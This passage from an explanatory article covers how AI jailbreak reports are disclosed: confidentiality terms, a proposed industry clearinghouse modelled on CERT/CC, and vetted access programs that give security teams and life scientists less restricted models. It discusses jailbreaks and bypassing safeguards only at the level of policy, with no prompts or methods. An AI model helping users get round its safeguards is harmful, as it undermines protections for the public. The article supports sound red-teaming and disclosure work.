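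There are good reasons to keep biological jailbreaks secret for longer, since the possible harm is greater and a published method can help attackers find variants, but not everything about them needs to be secret. For example, a researcher could safely report that a model had a universal jailbreak on a certain date and that the company took six weeks to fix it. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want agreements to protect full prompts and harmful answers, but to let researchers publish a general description after a fix or a set period, and report to governments and other affected companies.

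Strict agreements can also deter testers. Some commenters on the forum Hacker News said they would not sign the agreement for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 program. Testers who refuse to sign may publish their findings on social media instead, where criminals can use them before the company reacts.

### A shared clearinghouse

In the longer term, Gleave and Barton-Cooper want an independent organization to handle jailbreak reports for the whole industry. It would check who is submitting a report, rate the jailbreak by a common standard, and notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would have a limited time to fix the problem. Afterwards, the researcher could publish with credit and receive a reward funded jointly by the companies. The organization would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

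They take the idea from CERT/CC, a center at the Software Engineering Institute that has helped companies coordinate repairs of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. The tool is at an early stage, and companies can choose not to cooperate.

A clearinghouse would help most with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, and its statistics would be more credible than those of companies that rate themselves. It would also hold working jailbreaks for dangerous subjects, so a leak from it could do more damage than a leak from one company. Gleave and Barton-Cooper both report jailbreaks or lead people who do, so they have experience with the problem but also a stake in how it is solved.

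### Access without a jailbreak

Many people who run into a safeguard aren't trying to test it. A security professional may want help checking a client's network, a request that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block. Anthropic explains that this work looks the same as an attack and differs in who does it and with whose permission. A classifier can't reliably determine either from the conversation alone. A company that checks users' identities in advance can give them a less restricted model, so they no longer need a jailbreak.

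Only vetted organizations can use Claude Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Security teams and life scientists apply through separate verification programs. OpenAI's program for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, requires additional proof of identity and a description of the professional use. In April 2026, the program began offering a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security companies, organizations and researchers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI acknowledges in the application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, that these checks won't prevent all misuse.

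Users with vetted access don't risk a ban for bypassing safeguards. They also avoid the retries and loss of accuracy that many jailbreaks cause, so they can better measure what a model can do. On a test of scientific research tasks, for example, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

But results from Mythos can't show how well Fable's safeguards work. Researchers have to test Fable itself to learn how long its safeguards resist an expert, whether an old jailbreak works again after an update, or how many harmless requests the safeguards block. Permission to use a less restricted model for defensive work doesn't by itself include permission to attack the public one.

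Anthropic's biology bounty comes closer to solving this problem, because it gives participants free access to a model alias for authorized attacks. The alias reflects the company's latest model with its current classifiers, so the results apply to the real product. But the model behind the alias can change between tests, and the confidentiality agreement keeps others from checking the results.

Vetted access also depends on the company's choices. Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get into its programs, and that some applicants never received an answer. Students, journalists and hobbyists may have no organization or professional purpose to put on a form. Users of Mythos models must also generally let Anthropic keep the data for 30 days, which may be unacceptable to researchers who work with confidential material.

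Both companies' programs are for particular professions, such as network defenders and biologists. They don't cover researchers who study whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people in a mental health crisis. A less restricted model would be of little use to these researchers anyway, because they study how the public version responds to its users.
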